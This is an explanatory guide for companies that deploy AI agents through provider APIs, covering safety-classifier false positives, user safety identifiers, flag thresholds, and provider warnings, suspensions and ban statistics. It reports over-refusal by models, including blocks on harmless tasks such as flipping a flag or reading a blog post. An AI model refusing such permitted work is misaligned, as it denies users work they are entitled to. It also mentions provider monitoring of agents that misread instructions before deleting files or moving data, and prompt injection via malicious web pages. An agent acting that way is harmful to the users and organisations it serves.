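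The published figures give a rough idea of the scale, but none is an error rate for ordinary agent traffic. At launch, Fable 5 fell back to another model in under 5% of sessions, though The Hacker News (2026) points out that this includes justified blocks. In August, Anthropic reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its own testing. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* told Claude Code users to expect around 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session than under Fable 5's previous safeguards. Part of that drop came from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities. Both reductions are relative, so a deployer can't use them to work out how many harmless requests still fail.

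Independent tests found much higher rates in some fields. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Fable 5 fell back on about 8% of the tasks in a general index run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Evaluators reported refusals on about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, which tests agents on long tasks. Many of these refusals involved science questions, and Anthropic was intentionally using broad blocks in that field. The tests took place before the August update. The 35% figure is probably the most relevant of these for agents, but would be a poor estimate for an agent that mostly edits web applications.

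An anonymous and unreviewed test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, sent Fable 5 exam questions one at a time in June 2026. The classifiers blocked 43 of 120, including all 15 on high-school biology. They blocked none of the 15 on computer security and none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. A true block rate of 6% would still produce no blocks in 45 questions about one time in 16. The test is also weak evidence about agents, whose requests contain far more text than an exam question.

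Developers' reports come closer to real agent work, although outsiders usually can't check them. *Claude opus 4.7* (2026), a post on the forum of the code editor Cursor, describes blocks on requests such as changing a flag from true to false. The same prompt failed more and more often, which would fit a refused turn left in the history, but the post names two different model versions. SC Media reported complaints about Opus 4.7 from people in software development, structural biology and security teaching. It also quoted Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, as saying that Fable 5 rejected even ["innocuous tasks like reading a blog post"].

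The page of collected Claude Code reports cites a count by The Register, a technology news site, in which complaints rose from two or three a month in mid-2025 to more than 30 in April 2026. Some of that increase could be due to more people using the product.

For a short time, deployers also faced an intervention that gave them no visible signal to count. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with restrictions that weakened its help with developing AI models and did not notify the user, so an affected deployer would have seen only poor work from the model. Anthropic expected the restrictions to affect about 0.03% of traffic, Fortune (2026) reported. After an outcry, it switched to visible downgrades, according to Understanding AI.

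### Applying for approved access

Some products need content that classifiers block. A company that tests its clients' defences can't remove exploits from its work, so its remaining option is to ask the provider for looser safeguards.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), updated on 6 October, offers three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as incident response and malware analysis. Red Team Access covers authorised penetration testing and exploit development. Specialized Access is for tests of systems such as power grids. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though Red Team decisions were taking longer in October. Approved users may still find some permitted work blocked.

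The program is less useful to companies that serve others, because approval covers only internal use by default. A company needs separate permission for each service or product it offers to customers. Anthropic accepts applications for services in which the company's own staff operate the model and review the results, and for defensive products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. It doesn't yet accept them for products in which customers can prompt the model. Customers can prompt the invented agent, so the company could get approval to test its own code but couldn't use that approval to unblock its customers. Using it for customers without permission could get the company removed from the program.

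Other programs have similar limits. In June 2026, OpenAI restricted Trusted Access for managed workspaces to approved internal users and workflows, and barred those workspaces from extending it to customers. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program also covers internal research and development.

Customers may be able to apply for Defense or Red Team Access themselves, because Anthropic lets users of some third-party platforms apply through an enrollment link from the platform. If the invented company can't offer that link, it can send security tasks to a model whose safeguards allow them. Claude Opus 5, for instance, can scan source code for vulnerabilities, although its classifiers may block a request to write an exploit.

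## Tracing a flag to an end user

If the evidence points to a malicious user, the deployer has to work out which one. When an API response contains a refusal, the deployer can find the user with one lookup, as long as its server saved the user's ID with the request. Flags that the provider only counts are harder to trace, because the provider can refer to a user only by a label that the deployer sent with the original requests. The deployer therefore has to start sending labels before anything goes wrong.

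### What to send

OpenAI calls its label a `safety_identifier`. According to OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier*, it replaces an older parameter named `user` that had the same purpose. The value should be a unique, unchanging string for each person. In September 2026, OpenAI recommended but did not require it for products in which individual users interact with a model.

OpenAI tells deployers to hash the username or email address first, to avoid sending identifying information. Reversing a plain hash is impractical, but anyone with a list of email addresses can hash each one and look for a match. A keyed hash such as HMAC-SHA-256 prevents this by mixing in a secret that only the deployer knows. It's also better to hash an internal account number than an email address, because the identifier would change if the user changed their address. An HMAC-SHA-256 hash is usually written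 as 64 characters, which fits the 128-character limit that OpenAI gave for image requests in November 2026.

OpenAI suggests sending a session ID for visitors who haven't logged in. This lets a deployer trace a flag to one visit but not to a person, and a blocked visitor may be able to get around the block just by starting a new session. The invented company could reasonably switch off its agent's code execution and web search for people without an account.

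OpenAI's identifiers don't carry over between APIs or sessions. If a user types a question to the agent, asks for a diagram and then continues by voice, the application might use the Responses, Images and Realtime APIs, and its code for each one must send the same string. For voice, the string goes in a header called `OpenAI-Safety-Identifier`. If the user's browser connects to OpenAI directly, the application's server includes the header when it requests a short-lived secret for the browser, and OpenAI then ties the identifier to the session.

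If the team forgets the header, OpenAI can't connect the voice session to the user, so blocking that user's identifier presumably wouldn't stop them from talking to the agent.

OpenAI's November list of interfaces that accept an identifier doesn't include the Agents API, a service that runs agents for deployers. OpenAI opened the API as a public beta on 10 September. A company that moves its agent to it should check whether it can still label its users before relying on any of the protections described below.

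### The table that maps identifiers back

A notice about the identifier `9c41e7…` is useless to a deployer that can't match it to an account. The simplest solution is a table with one row per identifier, containing the internal account number, the provider that receives the identifier, the dates of first and last use, and any action the provider or deployer has taken. Access is best limited to the few employees who need it, because the table links pseudonyms to real people.

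With 20,000 users, the company could also recompute every hash in well under a second and look for a match. The table is mainly useful for accounts that no longer exist. Someone might spend a day asking for attack code and then delete their account a week before the warning arrives. If the company deletes the row along with the account, it can't tell whether the same person has since come back.

Companies often replace their secrets on a schedule, but a new hashing secret would give all 20,000 users new identifiers. OpenAI's blocks would then apply to identifiers that nobody uses any more, and its record of each user would start over. OpenAI might think the deployer was letting blocked users back in. The deployer can avoid this by saving each user's first identifier and continuing to send it after the secret changes.

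### What OpenAI reports about a user

OpenAI improved its reporting on individual users on 23 June 2026, when it released a Safety Usage Dashboard that shows blocked requests by `safety_identifier`. The dashboard covers only the Responses API, and it can't attribute a request to a user if the deployer sent no identifier.

By November, OpenAI also offered notices that a deployer's software can read, sent by webhook (an HTTP request to an address the deployer has chosen). According to OpenAI's *Webhook Events*, `safety.warning_issued` means OpenAI has issued a warning for one identifier in the organization, and `safety.deactivation_issued` means it has issued a deactivation. OpenAI didn't mention these notices in its June guide to safety checks, so a company that set up its integration then may still be relying on emails.

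The webhook contains a case ID, which the deployer's server uses to fetch the case. The fields in this table come from OpenAI's *Safety*, as of 22 November 2026, and the values are invented.

| Field | Value | Use to the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| `id` | A case ID | Something to quote to support |
| `created_at` | 09:14 UTC on a Tuesday | A starting point for searching the logs |
| `entity_identifier` | `9c41e7…` | Leads to user 4821 through the table |
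| `notice.type` | `warning` | The alternative is `deactivation` |
| `reason` | A short text, or null | May say what kind of misuse OpenAI found |

The case has no field for the prompt, the request ID or the number of flags. Its timestamp shows when OpenAI created the case, which may be days after the requests that led to it. The company therefore has to read user 4821's recent traffic and judge what OpenAI objected to.

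That is still much better than having no identifier, when the company would have to search all 1.4 million requests from that week. An average user sends 70 requests a week, and the abuser with 40 daily requests for attack code sends at least 280. A reviewer can read 280 in an afternoon, particularly after sorting them by refusals and moderation scores. An OpenAI case is therefore probably enough to find the abusive user. It's less useful for fixing an agent, because the engineer doesn't know which requests to examine.

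OpenAI gives more detail when it suspects the agent rather than the user. The misalignment checks mentioned earlier look for agents that may have misread their instructions before taking a consequential action, such as deleting files or transferring sensitive data. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* (September 2026), an alert from these checks includes a request ID and a response ID, which deployers can use to find the affected work in their own records. OpenAI warns that a flag doesn't establish that the user violated a policy. Deployers should keep these alerts out of their abuse counts so that users don't come under suspicion for an agent's mistake.

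A deployer that sends no identifiers may get very little information from OpenAI even if it asks. In *Urgent response to API policy warning*, a copy of an OpenAI support email that was online by July 2025, support staff wrote that they could not provide "specific details about the requests that triggered the warning". They listed possible causes, such as harmful user inputs, and suggested using the moderation endpoint. The new notices may have made such exchanges rarer, but only for deployers whose requests identify their users.

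### One user or the whole organization

Identifiers also affect whom OpenAI restricts. Under its cybersecurity checks, OpenAI may temporarily suspend an organization's access for all users if it hasn't implemented identifiers. If the organization sends a unique identifier for each end user, OpenAI may instead withdraw access only for the affected user, after human review and warnings. At the invented company, one user might then get a `cyber_policy` error instead of all 20,000. OpenAI says "may" in both cases, so identifiers don't guarantee the narrower restriction.

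OpenAI describes a harsher restriction in its general guide to safety checks. When it has high confidence that a violation occurred, it blocks the identifier completely, and later requests with that identifier get an `identifier blocked` error. OpenAI currently says it may restrict or block identifiers for risky or suspicious biology or chemical activity. As of 23 November 2026, as in June, it could not unblock an individual identifier.

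The guide isn't clear about whether the block covers all of OpenAI's models or only GPT-5. It says that the identifier loses access to OpenAI's models, but then says that the error applies to future GPT-5 requests. A deployer shouldn't assume that an older model will still answer a blocked user, and shouldn't send the user to one to get around the block.

If OpenAI mistakenly blocks a biology teacher's identifier, the teacher can't get it back. The deployer could issue a new one in seconds, but if it did this for everyone who complained, the blocks would be meaningless and the deployer might lose its own access. It would be safer to explain the case to OpenAI before issuing a new identifier and, in the meantime, serve the teacher through another provider whose policies allow the work.

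At least one Microsoft product, its healthcare agent service, gives the deployer more control. According to a copy of the service's documentation on another site, Microsoft automatically logs problematic prompts and blocks an end user who sends several in a short period. The deployer can see the prompts and the blocked users in a portal, and can unblock users itself.

Even with identifiers, a company that does nothing about a series of blocked users could lose service for its other users, because repeated violations still count against the organization.

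### Anthropic's optional IDs

Deployers can choose whether to send user IDs to Anthropic. If they do, Anthropic writes in *API Safeguards Tools* (June 2026), "we can more precisely pinpoint violations". It asks for cryptographically hashed IDs to protect end users' privacy.

Anthropic doesn't say on that page whether it will share the results with deployers. It doesn't promise to include the ID in a warning, describe a report of flags by user, or offer to restrict one ID instead of the organization. It does advise deployers to store an ID with each API call so they can find specific violating content in their own systems. That would help most if Anthropic sometimes quoted those IDs in its notices, which it doesn't commit to doing.

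For now, a company that uses Claude has to do most of the tracing itself. Each classifier refusal arrives in a response to a known request, so the company can count refusals by user without Anthropic's help. That count doesn't include flags that Anthropic raises outside the response. Anthropic also offers free real-time moderation filters on request, which could give the company a second count for comparison.

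Anthropic recommends that customers who use Claude through Bedrock store prompts and completions in a private storage bucket. If a company also labels each request by user, it can search one person's traffic much as it would on any other platform.

### Microsoft's report on abusive users

Microsoft has documented a much more detailed report on individual users than OpenAI or Anthropic. It is part of the risk and safety monitoring for models deployed through Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosted service for OpenAI's models. For each potentially abusive user, it contains:

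- the user's GUID, a random-looking identifier that the deployer sent in the `user` field
- an abuse score from 0 to 1
- the change in that score over the selected period
- the date of the evaluation
- the number and share of the user's requests that were abusive, in total and by category.

Microsoft last described the report this way in July 2025, so a deployer should check that it is in the Azure portal before relying on it. At that time, the report was available in the East US, Canada East, France Central, Sweden Central and Switzerland North regions.

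The deployer has to supply the storage by connecting an Azure Data Explorer database to the model deployment and giving the Azure OpenAI resource permission to write there. It then grants read access to the staff who need the results. Microsoft chose this arrangement to protect user data and leave customers in control of it. An analyst at the invented company could join the results to the account table with one query and see each suspect's payment history, sign-up date and recent tasks.

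*Introducing Risks & safety monitoring feature in Azure OpenAI Service* (Qiyang, 2024) describes how Microsoft calculated the score at launch. Several detectors, including small machine learning models and prompts to large language models, annotated the user's requests. Microsoft combined these annotations across all harm categories into a weighted score, then selected either the users above a threshold or the top *N* users.

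Microsoft doesn't say whether the report lists the top 20 users or only those above a threshold. A top-20 list would contain 20 names even in a week when nobody misbehaves, while a threshold could leave the report empty. Microsoft also doesn't publish the weights behind the abuse score, which, like a moderation score, can't be read as a probability.

It is useful to have both the count and the share of flagged requests because some users send far more requests than others. Suppose one user had 60 flagged requests out of 70 last week, and another had 7 out of 1,400. Both would exceed a limit of five flags, but the first user's share is 86% and the second's is 0.5%, which is what a harmless heavy user would get from the false positive rate assumed earlier. Microsoft recommends checking the report against other signals before throttling or suspending anyone.

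The report has two limitations for a company like the invented one. Microsoft's monitoring covers only Azure's four harm categories, so a user who politely asks for attack code would probably never appear in it. The analysis also depends on the `user` field, which OpenAI has replaced on its own API. A team that copies OpenAI's current sample code to Azure will send `safety_identifier` instead, so its report may be empty.

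Qiyang also stressed that this feature is separate from Azure's abuse monitoring, which applies to the customer's whole Azure OpenAI resource. A deployer could therefore suspend everyone on the list and still hear from Microsoft about traffic the list didn't cover.

### Security alerts that include the prompt

Microsoft also sells Defender for Cloud, a security product that can warn deployers about attacks on their AI applications and give details that the other notices lack. In an announcement about protecting applications built on DeepSeek's models, Microsoft (2025) said the evidence in an alert includes the IP address, details of the model deployment and the suspicious user prompts that triggered it.

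By default, such an alert may not identify the end user, because the request comes from the deployer's server. Deployers can add a `user_security_context` object to their requests to provide details about the user. Microsoft introduced the object in Azure OpenAI API version 2024-10-01-preview and shows its fields in the alert. A code sample in Journey of the Geek's *Defender for AI and User Context*, a practitioner's blog post, fills in four of them: the end user's ID, their IP address, the application's name and an ID for the user's organization in Microsoft's login system.

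If someone tries to make the invented agent reveal another customer's files, an alert with all these fields would show the security team who made the attempt, from which address and in what words. In June 2026, Microsoft said that a deployer could use this information to block the user or to link incidents involving the same person.

*The Microsoft Defender for AI Alerts* (anas_hadidi, 2025) says that Defender covers both Azure OpenAI models and models accessed through Azure's model inference service. But as of May 2026, Microsoft didn't support the user context for models used through the model inference API, so a company could get an alert about one of these models without learning who was responsible.

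Defender's alerts also mainly cover attacks on the application, such as jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards), credential theft and data leaks. They aren't a record of the flags that Microsoft counts against the customer. Someone who uses the agent's normal features to write fraudulent emails may break Microsoft's rules without triggering a Defender alert.

Microsoft tells deployers to keep sensitive personal data out of the `user` field, but the blog's sample for Microsoft Defender puts an email address in the user ID. A request that follows both examples would contain both a pseudonym and the person's email address. A deployer that wants to keep its users pseudonymous can put the same hashed string in both fields.

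| Report | Finds the user | Gives a reason or category | Includes the prompt or request ID | Documented as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI safety case | Yes | A reason, which can be null | No | November 2026 |
| OpenAI misalignment alert | Only through the deployer's logs | Type of concern | Request and response IDs | September 2026 |
| Anthropic's use of hashed IDs | No report described | No report described | No report described | June 2026 |
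| Microsoft abusive-user report | Yes, with a score | Counts by category | No | July 2025 |
| Microsoft Defender alert | Yes, if the deployer adds user context | Type of attack | The suspicious prompts | February 2025 to June 2026 |

### How many flags make a suspect

Once a deployer can count flags by user, it needs to decide how many are too many. If the limit is low, some harmless users will exceed it by chance. With 70 requests a week and the 0.5% false positive rate assumed earlier, a harmless user of the hypothetical agent would average 0.35 false flags a week.

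If errors occur at random and everyone sends exactly 70 requests, the probability that a harmless user gets *k* flags in a week is

P(*k*) = C(70, *k*) × 0.005^*k* × 0.995^(70 − *k*),

where C(70, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* requests out of 70. Multiplying by 20,000 gives the number of innocent users the company should expect at each limit.

| Flags in a week | Innocent users who reach it |
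|---|---|
| 1 or more | 5,919 |
| 2 or more | 965 |
| 3 or more | 107 |
| 4 or more | 9 |
| 5 or more | 0.6 |

About nine people a week would reach four flags without doing anything wrong. If the company had three real abusers and suspended everyone with four flags, it would suspend three innocent people for each abuser. The innocent people would mostly be different each week, so about 450 of them would reach four flags at least once over a year.

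On these assumptions, a limit of five flags looks like an easy fix. It would catch fewer than one innocent user a week, and the abuser who sends 40 attack requests a day would still far exceed it.

Real errors, however, are concentrated among certain users, because classifiers react to subjects and people return to the same subjects every day. In the small anonymous test of Fable 5 described in the previous section, the classifiers blocked every biology question and no mathematics questions. A virologist and an accountant who use the same agent therefore face very different error rates.

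The next table shows the same total of 7,000 false flags a week if half of them fall on 1,000 users who work in security or biology.

| Group | Users | False positive rate | False flags per user each week | Innocent users with four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security and biology | 1,000 | 5% | 3.5 | 466 |
| Everyone else | 19,000 | 0.26% | 0.18 | About 1 |

The average error rate is still 0.5%, but the number of innocent users with four flags has risen from 9 to about 467, nearly all of whom work in security or biology. A company that suspended them would lose almost half of its users in those fields. They are probably the users who most need a capable research agent.

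Raising the limit to nine flags would reduce this group to about eight. But it would usually miss a security user who sends only three real attack requests a week, because that person would average about six flags, hardly more than an innocent colleague. No flag count can reliably separate the two, so someone has to read the flagged requests and, in some cases, ask the user what they are working on and whether they have permission.

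Developers who don't work in security may also be wrongly flagged. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer who says they build completely normal subscription software reports receiving a cyber abuse warning in Codex. OpenAI's response to their appeal didn't identify the prompt or the part of the policy involved. The developer points out that most such software includes logins, account management, exports, backups and administrative tools. A classifier might flag code for any of these, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell what triggered this warning.

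A sensible first step is to compare each user with others who do similar work. If the classifier wrongly flags 5% of requests, twelve flags a week would be ordinary for a penetration tester who sends 240 requests, but alarming for someone who edits marketing copy. The deployer should also count flags on a repeated passage only once, as explained earlier.

### When the identifier leads to the wrong person

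An identifier shows which account a request came from. Whether the account belongs to the abuser is a separate question.

OpenAI blocks a string, so a blocked person can get a new one by opening another account. OpenAI expects deployers to have controls that prevent this. Besides the card checks mentioned in the first section, it suggests linking each account to an existing Google, LinkedIn or Facebook login. The invented company could keep a fingerprint of each blocked user's payment card and compare new sign-ups with it. A determined abuser can get another card, but that takes more time and money than getting a new email address.

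Shared accounts cause the opposite problem. If a customer with 50 employees uses one login, all 50 have the same identifier, and one person's requests can get it blocked for everyone. The flag count is also misleading, because at 0.35 false flags per person per week, 50 harmless employees would collect about 17 a week. Separate logins solve both problems. If a business customer runs its own login system, the deployer can ask for a pseudonymous ID for each employee and combine it with the customer's account number before hashing.

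Someone may also have stolen the account. If user 4821 has asked about spreadsheets for a year and suddenly requests malware at 3 a.m. from a new country, the deployer should consider this possibility before closing the account. It can end all active sessions, require a new password and ask the user what happened. An IP address in the deployer's own log, or in a Defender alert, would help it judge whether the account was stolen.

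A stolen API key is more serious, because the thief can call the provider directly. Those requests bypass the company's server, so they don't appear in its logs, and they carry either no identifier or one the thief chose. If OpenAI reports an identifier that the company never issued, a stolen key is a likely explanation. Since August 2026, OpenAI has let customers group usage and costs by API key, so the company can compare each key's usage with its own request log. If OpenAI recorded 230,000 requests on a day when the company's server sent 200,000, the other 30,000 need an explanation. OpenAI advises revoking a compromised key promptly, and in September it added expiry dates for new keys, which limit how long a thief can use a stolen key if nobody notices the theft.

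Agents make it harder to say who "the user" is. Suppose an agent sits in a team's chat channel, reads messages from 30 people and prepares a summary every night. Its request to the model might contain one employee's harmful instructions, but no employee sent the request. If the request carried the team administrator's identifier, any flag or block would apply to the wrong person.

It would be better to use the identifier of the person who started the task, if there is one, and to give each shared job its own identifier. A block would then stop one shared job, such as a nightly summary, without affecting the administrator's account. The record of origins described in the previous section can show who wrote the offending message. It is also the main protection for a user whose agent read a malicious web page, because OpenAI would attribute the resulting flag to that user's identifier even though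 a stranger wrote the text.

Requests from subagents need the identifier too. If the main agent passes a security question to a subagent whose code builds its own requests, the flagged request may reach OpenAI without the identifier, while the harmless requests around it include it. The dashboard would then show nothing unusual about the user.

One user's abuse can be spread over several providers. A company that chooses between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models for each task might send each provider a third of a user's requests. If the user gets three flags a week from each provider, the company could count nine, while each provider counts only three. The company has to convert the providers' signals into one event format and store them under its internal account number for the user. It can still send each provider a different hash for the same user, so that providers can't match its users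 by comparing hashes.

The company can't do the same for people who spread their requests over several deployers. Only a provider could notice that pattern. Identifiers wouldn't help the provider much, because each deployer hashes its user IDs with its own secret, so the same person's identifiers wouldn't match across deployers. The provider would have to recognise the person from the content and timing of the requests.

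## Responding to warnings, restrictions and suspensions

Tracing users helps a deployer act before its provider does. If the deployer acts too late, the provider may warn, restrict or suspend the whole organization. The deployer then has to reply, sometimes by a deadline, to an email that may not name a user or a request. Providers document the order of these steps fairly clearly but mostly leave out the timing.

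### How each provider escalates

OpenAI has two enforcement sequences that involve seven days, and they are easy to confuse. In the general one, OpenAI emails a warning with a time limit, usually seven days, during which the deployer can fix the problem. If the high-risk requests continue past the limit, OpenAI stops the organization's access to GPT-5.

The second sequence is the temporary loss of access that produces the `cyber_policy` error. In November 2026, OpenAI told deployers to contact support if they needed access back "before the 7-day period ends", so in this case the seven days appear to be the length of the restriction. OpenAI mentions that warnings come before a restriction on a single identified user, but it mentions none before a restriction on an organization that sends no user identifiers. Such an organization should be ready to lose access to these models without notice.

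OpenAI's help page on account notices describes warnings, temporary suspensions and permanent closures as separate decisions. A warning alone doesn't restrict the account. For some violations, OpenAI may warn the customer first and close the account if the problem continues or the stated deadline passes. A customer therefore can't count on getting a warning first.

In October 2026, Anthropic didn't say how long API customers have to respond or how many warnings come before a ban. It can also put an organization on hold because of unusual activity while its members' accounts stay in good standing. Members see the hold when they log in and can request a review.

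Microsoft makes the clearest commitment to let customers respond. In July 2025, it said that customers who received its email about confirmed abuse would typically have a chance to explain or fix the behaviour and prevent a recurrence, except in severe or recurring cases. An explanation should probably address the factors Microsoft uses in its scoring, which are how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, and whether the pattern looks intentional, as a series of jailbreak attempts would. If all the attempts came from one user whom the customer has since removed, the customer should say so.

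For the Gemini API, Google listed four possible steps in April 2026: an email to discuss the customer's use, temporary limits, a temporary suspension and, for serious violations, permanent closure. In a September 2025 version of its abuse monitoring page for Google Cloud, Google warned that customers who didn't address a problem could lose access to Vertex AI or Google Cloud services. Losing Google Cloud would be far worse for a company that also keeps its database and web servers there.

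Amazon first emails a request for information, as mentioned in the first section. In November 2026, AWS said a suspension might cover a single model or all of Bedrock. According to AWS's *Abuse notice FAQs*, a notice may set a deadline, and a customer who needs longer can reply with the amount of time and the reason. These FAQs mainly concern outside reports of spam, phishing and similar activity, so Bedrock notices may work differently. AWS's *Abuse reporting FAQs* add that if a suspension is necessary, AWS tries to disable only the resource involved.

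| Provider | Time to respond | What can stop working | How to contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, general sequence | Usually seven days | GPT-5 for the organization | Appeal link in the email, or a form |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | None described for a whole organization | Models rated High or Critical | Support |
| Anthropic | None stated | Access to its products and services | Email for a warning; form after login for a ban |
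| Microsoft | A chance to respond, with no length stated | Azure OpenAI resources or features | Abuse appeal process |
| Google, Gemini API | None stated | The Gemini API; other Google services as a last resort | Appeal link in the notice |
| Google Cloud | None stated | Vertex AI or Google Cloud services | Objection button, according to users |
| Amazon Bedrock | None stated for Bedrock; general notices may set a deadline | One model or all of Bedrock | Reply to the email |

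### What published notices contain

Customers who publish a notice are usually complaining about it, so the public examples probably over-represent vague notices. These examples still give a better idea than the documentation does of the information a deployer may receive.

In *API Policy Violation Warning*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum from the time of GPT-4o, the developer of an app with thousands of users described a warning that apparently named a category of violation and set a 14-day deadline. That is twice the usual period, so deployers should follow the deadline in their own notice. The developer asked whether OpenAI would measure the share of requests that violated its policy and whether an email would confirm that the account was back in good standing, but nobody in the thread knew. More than a week after the warning, the developer had made some changes but had not heard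 back.

Another developer in the thread had received a more specific notice but couldn't use it, because the ID in the email matched none of the developer's users and wasn't in the format the developer sent to OpenAI. One reply suggested that someone had broken into the endpoint and was sending requests with a made-up ID. OpenAI may instead have used an internal ID. The safety cases that OpenAI added in 2026 should reduce this confusion, because they identify users by the deployer's own ID for them.

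The previous section quotes a support reply in which OpenAI appears to refuse to identify the requests behind a warning. That reply, *Urgent response to API policy warning*, is weaker evidence because it is a printout of an email on a third party's file storage, and nothing there confirms that OpenAI sent it. If it is genuine, OpenAI had reinstated the organization without telling the customer what had gone wrong.

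Microsoft's customers may not recognise an enforcement action. Le (2026), in *Azure AI Foundry*, wrote that he ran a small batch of requests in May 2026, and Azure then reported suspicious activity and wouldn't let him deploy any model. The error message only told him to contact support. An automatic answer on the same page suggested a support request about quotas or technical problems. Three days later, a Microsoft moderator explained that the abuse detection system had temporarily blocked the resource and that changing settings wouldn't unblock it. The moderator listed general patterns that can cause a block, such as repeated or very frequent requests, but didn't identify which one applied. Microsoft's documentation describes an email and a chance to explain, but Le seems to have received neither, so automatic blocks may follow a different process.

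According to customers, Google's notices range from naming no violation category to naming a fairly specific one. *Gemini Access Blocked for "Policy Violation"* quotes a Google Cloud message about the customer's project that cited a "critical problem with your Gemini usage" but no rule beyond the terms of service. The customer expected a decision on the appeal within two business days but had heard nothing after two weeks. In *Gemini API - Negative experience*, a developer whose application converted data into JSON lost an appeal because of "egregious/multiple violations" that Google didn't specify.

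A third customer, in *Paid Tier 3 Gemini API User Suspended for “Hijacked Resources”*, was at least given a category, “hijacked resources,” which suggests a stolen key or a compromised server. The customer had started replacing keys and tightening login security, but still didn't know whether the suspension was triggered by an intruder or by their own setup, which may have routed requests through a gateway.

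| Notice, as a customer reported it | Rule or category | Date of the activity | Request | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI warning to an API deployer | Apparently a category | Not reported | Not reported | An ID in one case, which matched no user |
| Azure OpenAI block | "Suspicious activity" | None | None | None |
| Google Cloud policy notice | Terms of service | "Recently" | None | None, only the project |
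| Gemini API suspension | Hijacked resources | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

None of these customers reported receiving a request ID, which a deployer could use to find the user, the task and the text in its log within minutes.

### The Belo suspension

The best-documented case of a provider suspending a whole company is Anthropic's suspension of Belo, a Latin American app for money transfers, currency exchange and prepaid cards. On 17 April 2026 (18 April in some reports), Belo's chief technology officer, Pato Molina, wrote on X that Anthropic had shut down more than 60 accounts at the company without explanation. He attached the notice from Anthropic's Safeguards Team. According to Mint, the notice cited "a high volume of signals associated with your account which violate our Usage Policy".

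The notice didn't say what the signals were, which part of the policy they concerned or which employee had caused them. Molina said he had no idea what Belo had violated. The only way he could find to appeal was a Google Form.

The suspension cut employees off from their conversation histories, the integrations that connected Claude to other tools, and the skills they had set up. Belo also had access to Google's Gemini, but Molina pointed out that switching would mean losing the histories and the processes built around Claude. He said the company would move its software development to OpenAI's Codex if Anthropic didn't resolve the problem soon.

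More than 15 hours after his first post, Molina announced that Anthropic had restored access. "Apparently it was a false positive," he wrote. He also posted an email in which Anthropic said it had investigated the appeal and apologised for the inconvenience. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) notes that nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the appeal or the publicity led to the reversal. A company whose technology chief has few followers therefore can't tell from this case whether an appeal alone would be enough.

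Belo's employees used these accounts for their own work. The case shows that an Anthropic notice can give a company nothing to investigate, and that the company can lose access before anyone there knows about a problem. It doesn't show how Anthropic treats a deployer whose end users misbehave, because it didn't involve an application that sends customers' requests through the API.

### Similar reports that remain unconfirmed

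An employee of an agricultural technology company describes a similar case on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers (alpinisme, *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*). The employee says that about 70 colleagues woke up to suspension emails, and that a day and a half later Anthropic hadn't replied to their appeals. The keys for the company's separate API account still worked and Anthropic still sent a bill, but the administrators couldn't see usage or billing because the ban covered their email addresses.

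Nobody has confirmed this account, and the details vary. Raw Signal's *A Reddit post claims Anthropic suspended an entire organization without warning* quotes a nearly identical post that puts the number of users at about 110. A deployer can still take the simple precaution of giving the people who manage its API account separate administrator addresses that nobody uses to chat with Claude, so that a ban on staff accounts is less likely to lock them out.

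In November 2026, many OpenAI users reported that their accounts had suddenly been closed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) describes the reports as unverified. A Russian technology site's article, *Пользователи ChatGPT жалуются на внезапные блокировки аккаунтов без предупреждения* (2026), relays users' complaints that they had received no email and that OpenAI rejected one appeal in about a minute. OpenAI hadn't explained the closures by 8 November. A Chinese article published that day, 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), says the reports came mostly from people who had resold API credits, shared accounts or turned Codex subscriptions into an unofficial API. If so, many of them were unlike ordinary deployers, though some users denied doing any of this.

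According to the same article, OpenAI had earlier banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse" over reverse engineering, then restored the account with an apology 11 days later. If that's accurate, even a successful appeal can take longer than the seven days in either of OpenAI's sequences.

According to *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026), a developer wrote later that month, on 28 November, that he had lost his Google account while trying to use Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Google acknowledged the suspension but called it a mistake by its systems for detecting hijacked accounts and denied any connection with AI use. In its statement, which NDTV Profit's *Can Gemini Or Antigravity Policy Violation Affect Your Entire Google Account?* reproduces, Google said its standard approach to violations on Gemini or Antigravity was to warn the user first and then disable only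 that service.

*Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy* (Sharma, 2026) reported that Google had written this limit into Antigravity's terms by 1 December. But Google's other policies allow broader restrictions. The April page for the Gemini API lists closing access to "other Google services" as a last resort, and Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page says repeated violations may lead to restrictions on the Google account. A company that builds on the Gemini API would be safer using an account that it doesn't need for email or documents.

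### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic publishes figures on bans twice a year in its Transparency Hub. In the second half of 2025, it banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans (Anthropic, 2026). The July 2026 update gives much larger numbers for the first half of 2026. The first two rows of the table come from the February and August 2025 editions, and the last two columns are calculated from the others.

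| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals per 100 bans | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

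Bans rose about eightfold between the last two periods, while reversals rose about 25-fold. About 96 of every 100 banned accounts never led to an appeal, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how many of those bans were mistaken. The figures therefore don't show that 10.6% of Anthropic's bans are wrong, or that the share of mistaken bans has tripled.

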